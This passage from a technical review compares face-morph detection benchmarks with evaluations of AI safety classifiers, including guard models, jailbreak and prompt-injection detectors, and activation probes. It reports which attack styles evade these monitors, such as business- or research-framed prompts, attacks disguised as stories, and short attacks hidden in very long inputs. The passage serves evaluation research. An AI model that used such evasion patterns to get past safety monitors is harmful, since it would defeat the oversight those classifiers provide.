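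The choice of genuine photographs also mattered for differential detectors. At the threshold its developers chose, a detector from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, missed 3% of the morphs in one automated set and wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine portraits used to make them. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 38% of mugshots. A developer who had tested only on good portraits would have thought the detector nearly ready for use. When NIST set the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of mugshots, the detector missed between 2% and 16% of morphs across six sets. When NIST allowed only 1%, it missed nearly all of them.

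### Printing, scanning and compression

Many passport offices receive photographs on paper and scan them, which can erase the fine traces that single-image detectors look for. NIST tested this by printing 61 of the Bologna-method morphs on a photo printer and scanning them, along with genuine photographs.

Most detectors caught nearly all the scanned morphs, but only because they flagged most scanned photographs. Two flagged every genuine one. The Bologna detector had a false alarm rate of only 5%, but it missed 49% of the scanned morphs, having missed none of the same morphs in digital form. These percentages are rough because there were only 61 morphs, but both kinds of failure are too large to be chance.

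In NIST's tests of image resolution, sharper images produced fewer false alarms but more missed morphs at the same threshold. An office that set its threshold on low-resolution photographs and later bought better scanners would miss more morphs, even with the same detector.

Compression raises a similar problem. In *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, a talk at a NIST conference, Marriott (2025) tested a detector from the company IDEMIA on face images compressed to as little as 1,100 bytes, small enough for a QR code. Light compression did not increase misses. Heavy compression increased or reduced them depending on the file format, and lower-quality images caused more false alarms. Adjusting the threshold for file size helped little. Retraining the detector on compressed images helped more, but it was still far less accurate than on uncompressed ones. Marriott recommends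 at least 20 kilobytes for images of the dimensions tested, and using QR codes only for photographs from trusted capture.

### Results since 2025

Detectors have improved greatly since 2020. NIST reported in August 2025 that single-image detectors caught as many as 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate when they had trained on examples from the program that made the morphs. Detection could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar programs. The Bologna detector showed the same pattern in 2020, and researchers have examined its causes by leaving attack types out of training.

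Differential detectors performed more consistently. The best caught between 72% and 90% of morphs across public and secret methods, whereas in 2020 no differential detector caught more than 6% at a 1% false alarm rate. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan said that one of the leading differential detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs at the same false alarm rate.

Differential detection may have improved between those two reports even if its overall result did not. NIST makes the test harder by adding new morphing methods as they appear, including two recent ones based on diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators. Developers can still compare scores on the older sets because NIST reports results for each method separately.

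Vendors can also choose which set to advertise. In an undated account of its NIST results, the German company secunet reports that its differential detector caught 82% of manually made morphs with a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% with a rate of about 4%. These are strong results on a high-quality set, but they don't cover morphs made by other methods.

### Guard models on new prompts

Tests of AI safety classifiers have often used public collections of harmful prompts. Any developer can train on these, deliberately or by accident, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Young (2025) checked for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by running ten openly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones.

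Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy of the ten guard models. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the test prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this.

The two groups are hard to compare because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, while only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that rarely flags a prompt gets most of the harmless ones right, so it scores much higher on the public group even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below use Young's totals to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught, assuming that it did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

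| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | about 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
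| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

The drop for the three strongest models is real, and for Qwen3Guard it is slightly larger than published. But LlamaGuard's 26-point drop nearly disappears, because it caught few harmful prompts in either group and its higher accuracy on the public prompts came from the harmless ones. Young's conclusion that every model did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too broad.

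These estimates use Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The stated overall total is 1,445, but the counts for the individual sources add up to 1,545. The totals apparently leave out 100 harmless prompts.

The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age, which is a harder problem. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful. Young wrote many of the new ones to hide the purpose behind a plausible business or research setting, and says this may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The ten models made errors on 96.8% of the business-framed prompts and 76.6% of the research-framed ones, compared with 8.9–27.8% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Old prompts written in the same indirect way might have been just as hard.

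Some of the new prompts may also be hard because the right answer is debatable. One example in the paper is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Taken alone, this is an ordinary question from someone trying to prevent fraud. Young reports very high agreement among the annotators, but people who share a view of the project can agree on a label that a user would dispute.

A tester could separate novelty from difficulty by writing new prompts in both styles, open and indirect, and comparing each with public prompts of the same style. If a guard model did worse on new open requests than on old open ones, memorisation would be a much better explanation. Young's 145 prompts are enough to establish a 57-point drop, since the margin of error is about 8 points. But most of the new categories have only ten prompts, which is too few to compare models within a category.

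Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small drop of 6.5 points. But this model was wrong about half the time on harmful prompts of either kind. A classifier that guessed at random would have no drop, so the size of the drop is only useful alongside the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it in about 11% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in about 14%. A benchmark needs a rule for counting such outputs. Morph testers have a milder version of this problem when a detector fails to process an image. BOEP counts the failure as an alarm, while NIST's 2020 edition left it out of the error rates and reported it separately. For a guard model, the right rule depends on whether the surrounding system blocks a request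 or lets it through when it can't read the verdict.

### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper contrast in *GuardNet*. They built a small detector for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an AI model's input to make it misbehave. They compared it with other detectors on two sets of prompts. The first was a private set of 50 prompts written by an AI model. The researchers acknowledge that this set overlaps with publicly known attacks. The second was a set of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless.

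They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on the overlapping set and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

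However, the table presents the zero as the best F1 at any threshold, which can't be quite right. A detector with a low enough threshold flags everything, which on this set gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a fixed threshold at which the detector caught almost nothing. Another measure in the same table shows that the detector scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 60% of the time, which is poor but better than the 50% that guessing would give.

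The two sets also test different tasks. The 50 prompts include injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench's list consists of plain requests, which contain no trick for an injection detector to find. This difference may explain some of protectai-v2's collapse. The result is good evidence that a perfect score on overlapping data can be useless for predicting performance on new data, and weaker evidence that memorisation caused the collapse.

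The two studies also disagree about JailbreakBench. Young treats it as public material that guard models may have trained on, while Neves and colleagues treat it as unseen by every detector they tested. Both could be right about their own detectors, but outsiders rarely know what a classifier was trained on, and with sealed prompts they wouldn't need to.

### Thresholds tuned to the test

GuardNet's own results show that the choice of threshold can also overstate accuracy. On the 50 overlapping prompts, the same detector had an F1 of 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65.

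Developers can legitimately choose a threshold if they do it on separate data and don't change it afterward. But Neves and colleagues could find the best threshold for JailbreakBench, 0.80, only by checking the test labels. Even then, the F1 was 0.714, compared with 0.667 for flagging every prompt, and there were false alarms on 53% of harmless prompts.

Neves and colleagues themselves warn that tuning on the final test set makes results overly optimistic. A company can't retune its classifier for each attack, because it doesn't know which attack is coming. A fair comparison would set one threshold using harmless traffic and keep it for every set of attacks, as NIST does with its mugshots. Young's comparison has a related gap because it ran the guard models with their default settings, and they wrongly flagged from under 1% to 36% of harmless prompts. Some of the differences in how many harmful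 prompts they caught may reflect how readily each model flags prompts in general.

### What a sealed benchmark for safety classifiers would need

Grother describes NIST's face benchmarks as independent, free, regular and open to developers worldwide, with large sealed datasets and public results. NIST treats each program as a black box, so companies can take part without revealing how their software works. Most of this could apply to safety classifiers, but text systems pose some practical problems.

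The first difficulty is keeping the prompts secret. Morph detectors run on NIST's computers, so the test images stay there. Many companies offer their safety classifiers only as an online service, and sending prompts to that service reveals them to the developer. The evaluator would need either a copy of the classifier to run in isolation or a firm agreement that the company won't keep the prompts. An activation probe is even harder to test, because the whole model it protects would have to run under the evaluator's control.

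The benchmark would also need far more harmless prompts than existing studies use. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's trial system, a test with 500 harmless prompts would usually produce no false alarms, and a test would need about 200,000 to produce 100. The harmless prompts should include many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as biology and computer security. Otherwise a classifier could do well by flagging a topic instead of an attack, much as the Bologna detector may have recognised a collection of photographs. Real conversations would be the best source, but they are private, so the evaluator would need users' consent or convincing substitutes.

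The evaluator would have to keep some attack methods secret, as well as some prompts, and report the misses for each method at the same false alarm rate. It would need to count an unflagged attack as a miss only if the attack also drew a harmful answer from the model. It would also have to keep the old methods as it added new ones, so that developers could tell whether scores rose because the classifier improved or because the test got easier.

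Young's study has some of these features. It used new prompts, withheld the detailed attack templates and reported errors by category. But it was a single study rather than a continuing service, and it had no common false alarm rate. It also left out commercial classifiers, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies' terms of service restrict adversarial testing. A continuing benchmark could include these classifiers only if the companies agreed to submit them, as developers of morph detectors do with NIST.

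## Experiments on attack types absent from training

NIST's sealed tests show that detectors miss many morphs from unfamiliar programs, but the tests can't show why, because NIST doesn't control what each developer trains on. Other researchers train a detector themselves on morphs from one program, test it on morphs from several others, and compare the error rates. If all the test morphs are made from the same collection of photographs, most of the difference in error should come from the morphing method.

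### One morphing program in training, several in the test

Many recent papers use SMDD, a public dataset of synthetic faces, to train detectors. Its roughly 25,000 bona fide images come from the image generator StyleGAN2. Its 15,000 morphs are blends of those images, all made with OpenCV, a free image-processing library. SMDD therefore gives a detector examples of only one way to make a morph.

*SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) compares seven such detectors on morphs of real photographs from two collections, FRLL and FERET. One of them, PW-MAD, learned from labelled morphs and bona fide images, which is the usual approach. The table gives its equal error rates.

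| | FRLL photographs | FERET photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV morphs (method in training) | 2.5% | 16.1% |
| StyleGAN2 morphs (method not in training) | 17.2% | 20.9% |

On FRLL photographs, the unfamiliar method raised the error rate from 2.5% to 17.2%. But the rate rose almost as much, to 16.1%, when only the photographs changed. The error rate of MixFaceNet, another conventional detector, rose from 9.9% to 38.9% with the new method and to 20.6% with the new photographs.

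The problem would be worse in use than the equal error rate indicates. With its threshold set to miss 5% of OpenCV morphs, PW-MAD flagged 4% of the genuine FRLL photographs and 98% of the genuine FERET photographs as morphs.

In *FD-MAD*, the same three researchers (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) ran a similar experiment with their own detector. They trained it on SMDD and got an average equal error rate of 1.9% on one set of FRLL morphs, but 6.1% on another, MAD22. Both sets use FRLL photographs, so the different mix of morphing methods probably explains most of the gap.

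### What the detector learns instead

A classifier can learn to separate genuine photos from morphs by any consistent difference between them in the training data. A blending program may leave doubled edges, while an image generator may leave regular patterns too faint to see. A detector that has learned one program's traces will tend to accept a morph without them as genuine. *MorphGuard* (2025) warns that a model trained on automated morphs can learn from their visible flaws to recognise the program instead of the mixing of two faces.

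Detectors trained on SMDD may also wrongly learn to treat StyleGAN2's traces as a sign of a genuine photograph, because the dataset's bona fide images come from that generator. This would explain why the three detectors trained on labelled morphs in the *SRL-MAD* comparison all had error rates of at least 17% on StyleGAN2 morphs, whichever photographs the morphs came from. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, but retraining the same detectors on real faces would test it.

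*Face Morphing Attacks and Face Image Quality* (2022) lists other differences that come from the photographs: the source of the images, the choice of which faces to pair, compression, printing and scanning.

### Simulating the flaws

In *SelfMAD*, Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues (2025) train a detector without real morphs. They shift, stretch or resize a copy of a genuine photograph and blend it with the original, which misaligns the features much as a blending program does. They then add the frequency pattern of a random grid, checkerboard or set of stripes to imitate the traces of image generators. The classifier learns to separate these simulated attacks from genuine photographs, some of which have harmless changes in colour, brightness or sharpness. Because the flaws vary at random, the classifier can't rely on the traces of one program.

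SelfMAD's equal error rate on morphing methods absent from training was more than 66% lower than the best conventional detector's. This is a relative reduction, so a drop from 9% to 3% would count.

*MorphGuard* starts from the same diagnosis as SelfMAD but labels its training images in nearly the opposite way. SelfMAD labels a face blended with itself as an attack. *MorphGuard* makes morphs from two photographs of the same person and labels them bona fide, so that the model can't treat blending flaws alone as evidence of an attack. SelfMAD's labels let a model use flaws that most morphs share, but they could cause false alarms on genuine photographs that somebody has retouched. MorphGuard's labels match the actual threat more closely, since a morph of one person doesn't let a second person use the passport, but the model loses some useful clues.

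### Training on genuine images alone

A detector trained without morphs learns what bona fide images look like and flags anything unusual. It can't learn the traces of a particular morphing program. *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that early detectors of this kind had error rates of roughly 50% on unknown attacks, which is about as good as guessing. It proposes a better detector, SPL-MAD, which learns from large public collections of faces.

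SRL-MAD, the detector the 2026 paper is named after, checks images for unusual frequency content. In a natural photograph, signal strength falls fairly regularly as frequency rises, so fine detail is weaker than coarse structure. SRL-MAD fits this decline for each image and subtracts it. It then summarises what remains in low, middle and high frequency bands and compresses the result into a single number. It classifies an image as a morph if this number is far from those of bona fide images.

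### Starting from a pretrained model

*MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025) starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's training images are far more varied than those in any set of morphs. *MADation* leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged, adds small trainable matrices to some of its layers, and trains those together with a final classification layer on SMDD.

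CLIP's pretraining helped MADation, but the model still needed adapting to the task. With the larger of two versions of CLIP, MADation's average equal error rate was 16.9 percentage points lower than that of the same network trained from scratch, and 8.1 points lower than when CLIP was kept fixed and only the final layer was trained.

*XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) also uses CLIP's ability to read text. ChatGPT wrote 40 descriptions of genuine faces and 40 of morphs, covering identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. The method first adapts CLIP's text encoder to move the two groups of descriptions far apart, then adapts the image encoder to place each training image near the descriptions of its own class.

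### Which gains hold up

*SRL-MAD* compares most of these approaches, with SelfMAD++ in place of its predecessor, SelfMAD. The table gives equal error rates in percent, with PW-MAD as the conventional baseline.

| Test morphs | PW-MAD | MADation | SPL-MAD | SRL-MAD | SelfMAD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRLL, OpenCV | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| FRLL, FaceMorpher | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
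| FRLL, AMSL | 4.4 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| FRLL, WebMorph | 9.9 | 24.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| FRLL, StyleGAN2 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| FRLL, diffusion model | 11.3 | 24.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FERET, OpenCV | 16.1 | 15.0 | 25.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| FERET, FaceMorpher | 8.4 | 7.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| FERET, StyleGAN2 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | 10.3 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

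The averages for SPL-MAD and SelfMAD++ are recalculated from the rates above them, because the published averages (14.3% and 1.0%) don't match.

Only SelfMAD++ did well in every test. But it uses a pretrained model, so the simulated flaws may not fully explain its results. Its developers also knew what traces blending programs and image generators leave, and designed the simulations to match. A new morphing method that leaves different traces would be a harder test. Some of the reported figures for SelfMAD++ look wrong. On WebMorph, its false alarm rate rises from 1.6% to 3.9% when the permitted miss rate goes from 5% to 10%, though it should fall or stay the same.

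SRL-MAD halved PW-MAD's average error rate, but not its worst error rates. On FaceMorpher morphs, its error rate was 0.1% for FRLL photographs and 16.5% for FERET photographs. On StyleGAN2 morphs, it was 13.0% for FRLL and 1.9% for FERET. A passport office couldn't predict how well the detector would work from the average, or from the morphing method alone.

MADation did worse than PW-MAD on average, even though pretraining had made it better than its own alternatives. Two papers by the same three researchers also give conflicting accounts of it. The table in *SRL-MAD* lists an error rate of 24% on diffusion morphs, while *FD-MAD* describes MADation as performing well on much of the same set and much of MAD22.

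The benefit of XSA-MAD's text stage depended on the kind of morph. Jin and colleagues compared the full method with a version that skipped this stage. On MIPGAN-I morphs, which an image generator produces, the text stage cut the equal error rate from 11.3% to 3.5%. On OpenCV morphs, the only kind in the training data, it raised the rate from 5.3% to 10.8%. The average equal error rate improved only from 6.8% to 6.1%. With false alarms held at 1%, the full method missed 3% of diffusion morphs but 61% of WebMorph ones.

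These tests are also less varied than they look, because six of the nine sets in the table and all of XSA-MAD's use FRLL photographs. MAD22 has only 204 bona fide images, too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate well. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) describes a detector that combines CLIP with measurements of fine texture. The detector beat nine recent ones in tests across four datasets and seven morphing methods, but Ramachandra still counts unseen morphing methods among the field's persistent problems.

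### Leaving out a dataset of prompts

The same design works for classifiers that look for attacks on AI models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary traffic. Fomin trained activation probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, treating two closely related datasets as a single one. The usual method, cross-validation, splits every dataset between training and testing, so the training data contains prompts very similar to each test prompt.

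Fomin compared the methods using the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one. For probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when datasets were left out of training. The share of malicious-benign pairs that the probes ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

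One of the datasets consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. When Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4%. The effect was also hard to predict. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B still caught 98.9% of those attacks, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B, a smaller model from Alibaba, caught none.

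Part of the reason may be that most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset. A simple classifier could do this from Llama's activations 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts by breaking the activations into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. If a feature reflects attacks in general, the probe should give it a similar weight whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was left out. Deleting those 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

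Seven standard remedies did little to improve accuracy on left-out datasets. The best raised it by 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered it by 1.75 points. It raised the share of attacks the probe caught by 21 points in one dataset but lowered it by 34 points in InjecAgent. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply remove it.

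SelfMAD's approach might be difficult to apply to AI safety classifiers. Many morphs come from a few similar processes, which leave flaws that researchers can simulate. Attack prompts share no such process, since a person can write one in any style.

### Gemini probes and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues designed their test around changes they expected in real use. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and some kinds of input appear only in the test set.

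| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests and short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, harmless cybersecurity questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations over several turns, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long inputs, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story | No | No | Yes |

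Even the short ordinary requests differ between the sets. The training requests come from one Google product, and the validation and test requests come from another. The test set contains only coding requests, while the validation set contains none. The team chose each probe's threshold on the validation set.

The long inputs contain up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, and the harmful ones have a short attack inserted somewhere. A simple probe averages the scores of all the tokens, so a short attack barely changes the result. An attention probe takes a weighted average that favours suspicious tokens, but it has the same problem when the input is long enough. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens and each gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack then makes up 99% of the total weight in an input with 100 ordinary tokens, but only about 1% in an input with 900,000.

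Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but it gives a long harmless input many more chances to produce one high score. As a compromise, the researchers take a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and use the highest.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
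| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last two rows show two fixes for the same failure. Adding long inputs to the training data worked slightly better than the window design, which was trained only on short inputs. But training on long inputs took 22 times the resources, because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory.

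A general language model can have this problem too. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to classify the inputs by reading them, it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

Even with the long-input problem fixed, the window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed only 2% of attacks using published jailbreaks, but 42% of those disguised as part of a story. These misses barely affect the paper's overall error score, which counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a miss. That weighting may suit a service where attacks are rare, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well the probe detects unfamiliar attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage needs both a suitable design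 and varied training data.

### A cyber-misuse probe on outside data

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and gives a new score at every token. Its training data consisted of about a million labelled segments from conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. Each segment is a separate request, action or explanation.

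The team set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments in the team's own test set. On CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark from Meta, it caught 78.7% of harmful requests.

The 14-point difference does not isolate how much the probe loses on new data, because the 93.1% covers both users' requests and the model's assistance, while the outside benchmark has only requests, each without earlier conversation. The next table compares results on requests only. Its last row summarises performance over all thresholds with a false alarm rate up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

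| | Own test set, requests only | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, 5% setting | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| Harmless requests flagged, 5% setting | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Harmful requests caught, 1% setting | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| Summary over thresholds | 0.909 | 0.867 |

At the 5% setting, the probe flagged fewer outside requests of both kinds, so part of the drop comes from lower scores overall. At the stricter 1% setting, the gap in harmful requests caught was less than four points. The summary score, which doesn't depend on the threshold, still shows a moderate loss.

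The labels also differ. A language model labelled the team's training and test sets by the same procedure, so a high score on that test set partly measures how well the probe learned the labeller's judgement. On the outside benchmark, the harmful and harmless requests come from separate collections, so a classifier can succeed by recognising which collection a request came from.

The probe also lost its advantage over other monitors. On the team's own segments, its summary score was 0.884, against 0.781 for the best of three general language models that read the text, but all three beat it on CyberSecEval.

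The probe performed worse on test conversations from deployment than on synthetic ones, which the team generated with an automated attacker. At the 5% setting, it caught 97.8% of harmful synthetic conversations and 92.5% of harmful deployment ones, while flagging 2.5% and 6.9% of the harmless ones, respectively. Moving the threshold would not remove the difference, because both kinds of error were higher on deployment data. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic conversations and 72.7% of harmful deployment ones.

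Alfano and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would help. They trained one version of the probe only on synthetic conversations and another on a mixture of synthetic, deployment and vendor data. The mixture raised the summary score on deployment and vendor conversations from 0.698 to 0.836, and lowered it on synthetic ones only from 0.937 to 0.930. Since the mixture contained slightly fewer segments, the improvement must have come from its variety.

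Tests within the synthetic data alone would not have revealed this weakness. When the team trained on simulated software tools and tested on real ones, the summary score was only 0.012 lower than after training on real tools. Training on conversations from a different AI model lowered it by at most 0.029. The synthetic conversations varied in their tools, models and styles of request, but they all came from the same generation system, much as SMDD's morphs all come from OpenCV.

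## Experiments that give the detector more evidence

More varied training data makes a morph detector less dependent on one morphing program, but a single-image detector still receives only the suspect photograph. Differential detectors also receive the live photograph of the traveller taken at the gate, and in NIST's sealed tests they were much better at detecting morphs made with unfamiliar programs.

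### Comparing the two faces

Many of these detectors reuse the vectors that a matcher computes. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, describe the basic design:

1. A face-recognition network turns the passport photograph and the live photograph into two vectors.
2. The detector subtracts one vector from the other.
3. A small classifier, trained on differences from known genuine and morphed pairs, scores the result.

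A matcher reduces the two vectors to one similarity score, and a good morph scores high enough to pass. The difference between the vectors still contains hundreds of numbers, so the classifier can learn to tell apart changes caused by a second face and changes caused by a new expression or different lighting.

The researchers built their test data to resemble a border crossing. They took passport-style photographs from two collections, FERET and FRGCv2, each with about 530 people, and made morphs with four programs. The live photographs were greyscale and varied in expression, and those from FRGCv2 also had uneven lighting and focus. The researchers trained each detector on one collection with morphs from one program, then tested it on the other collection with morphs from all four. They gave the same pairs of photographs to detectors that compare something other than identity. The table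 shows the range of equal error rates.

| What the detector compares | Tested on FRGCv2 | Tested on FERET |
|---|---|---|
| Identity vectors from ArcFace, an open network | 3.2–7.1% | 0.6–3.2% |
| Identity vectors from Eyedea, a commercial product | 10.3–17.2% | 2.9–8.3% |
| Identity vectors from FaceNet, an older design | 19.8–26.8% | 8.2–14.4% |
| Image texture | 38.6–51.3% | 12.9–37.7% |
| Positions of facial features | 41.2–45.5% | 35.6–43.0% |

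Every detector in the table had the live photograph. On FRGCv2, the ones that compared texture did little better than guessing, so a second image is not enough by itself. The detectors that did better compared the identities of the people in the two images, and their accuracy depended heavily on how well the network recognises faces.

The ArcFace detector also did well on sealed photographs at the University of Bologna. *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal error rate of 4.5% there, against 45.9% for a detector that compares texture. But when misses were held at 1%, the ArcFace detector flagged 18.9% of genuine pairs, far too many for an airport.

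### Subtracting the person at the gate

Demorphing is an attempt to undo the blend and recover the second person's face. According to *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Ferrara's team in Bologna was the first to recover an accomplice's face this way. The software aligns the live photograph with the passport photograph, subtracts part of the live one from the passport one, and rescales what is left.

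Suppose the passport photograph is an equal blend of an accomplice, *A*, and a wanted person, *C*, who is now standing at the gate. If the software subtracts 30% of the live photograph, the result is

(0.5*A* + 0.5*C* − 0.3*C*) / 0.7 ≈ 0.71*A* + 0.29*C*

The wanted person's share has fallen from 50% to 29%, so the matcher's score against the live photograph should drop. If the passport photograph is genuine, the same step gives (*C* − 0.3*C*) / 0.7 = *C*, and the score should barely change.

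This method needs no training on morphs. In tests by Scherhag and colleagues, its equal error rate was 3.4–8.6% on FRGCv2, close to that of the ArcFace detector. On Bologna's sealed photographs, it was 14.2%. Di Domenico and colleagues point out that a real morph is rarely a simple weighted sum, and that small errors in locating the facial features can spoil the subtraction.

Newer methods use image generators. One subtracts the live photograph's numerical code from the morph's code and generates a face from the remainder. Other researchers try to recover both faces from the morph alone, which *Facial Demorphing from a Single Morph Using a Latent Conditional GAN* (2025) describes as an ill-posed problem. Many different pairs of faces could produce the same morph. A trusted photograph of one contributor reduces this ambiguity by supplying one of the two faces.

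*diffDemorph* (Shukla and Ross, 2025) made progress on demorphing without a reference photo. Its diffusion model, trained on morphs of synthetic faces, recovered the component faces from real morphs made with several techniques and in several photographic styles. NIST has since added a demorphing track to its evaluation. A recovered face could help investigators identify the second person, which a detector's score can't do.

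### Morphing the photograph again

*Face Re-morphing*, from August 2026, tries the opposite operation. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki blend the passport photograph with the live one in equal parts. Their detection score is how much more similar the live photograph is to the blend than to the passport photograph. If the passport photograph is genuine, both photographs already show the same person, so blending them should change the similarity little. If it is a morph, blending in more of the traveller's face should raise the similarity noticeably.

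The test used FEI Morph, a dataset with seven morphing methods, and compared 400 genuine pairs with 56,000 morph pairs. The live photograph shows the wanted person in half of the morph pairs and the accomplice in the other half. The table gives equal error rates averaged over four face-recognition networks.

| Detection score | Wanted person in live photograph | Accomplice in live photograph |
|---|---|---|
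| Similarity of passport and live photographs, no re-morphing | 1.7% | 15% |
| Increase after re-morphing with a diffusion model | 1.1% | 11% |
| Increase after re-morphing with OpenCV | 1.2% | 12% |
| Increase after re-morphing with StyleGAN2 | 4.5% | 24% |

Comparing the two photographs directly accounts for most of the detector's performance. Re-morphing improves detection modestly with two of the programs and worsens it with StyleGAN2, which may distort the person's identity when it rebuilds the face.

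The vector calculation from the vulnerability tests helps explain why the gain is small. If the new blend fell exactly halfway between the two photographs, a genuine pair with a similarity of 0.7 would rise by 0.22 to 0.92, and a morph with a similarity of 0.54 would rise by 0.34 to 0.88. The morph would rise more only because it starts lower, so the new score would rank every pair in the same order as the old one. Any improvement has to come from how real blends differ from an exact halfway point.

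The experiment used only digital images, with no printing or scanning. The 1.7% in the first row also depends on genuine pairs being very similar, which they may not be when a gate compares a traveller with a photograph from eight years earlier.

### Why identity evidence lasts, and where it fails

Different morphing programs leave different traces, but every working morph contains a second face. An attacker can't remove it without making the passport work for only one person. Making the morph look more like the accomplice doesn't hide the second face at the gate either, because the morph then looks less like the wanted person.

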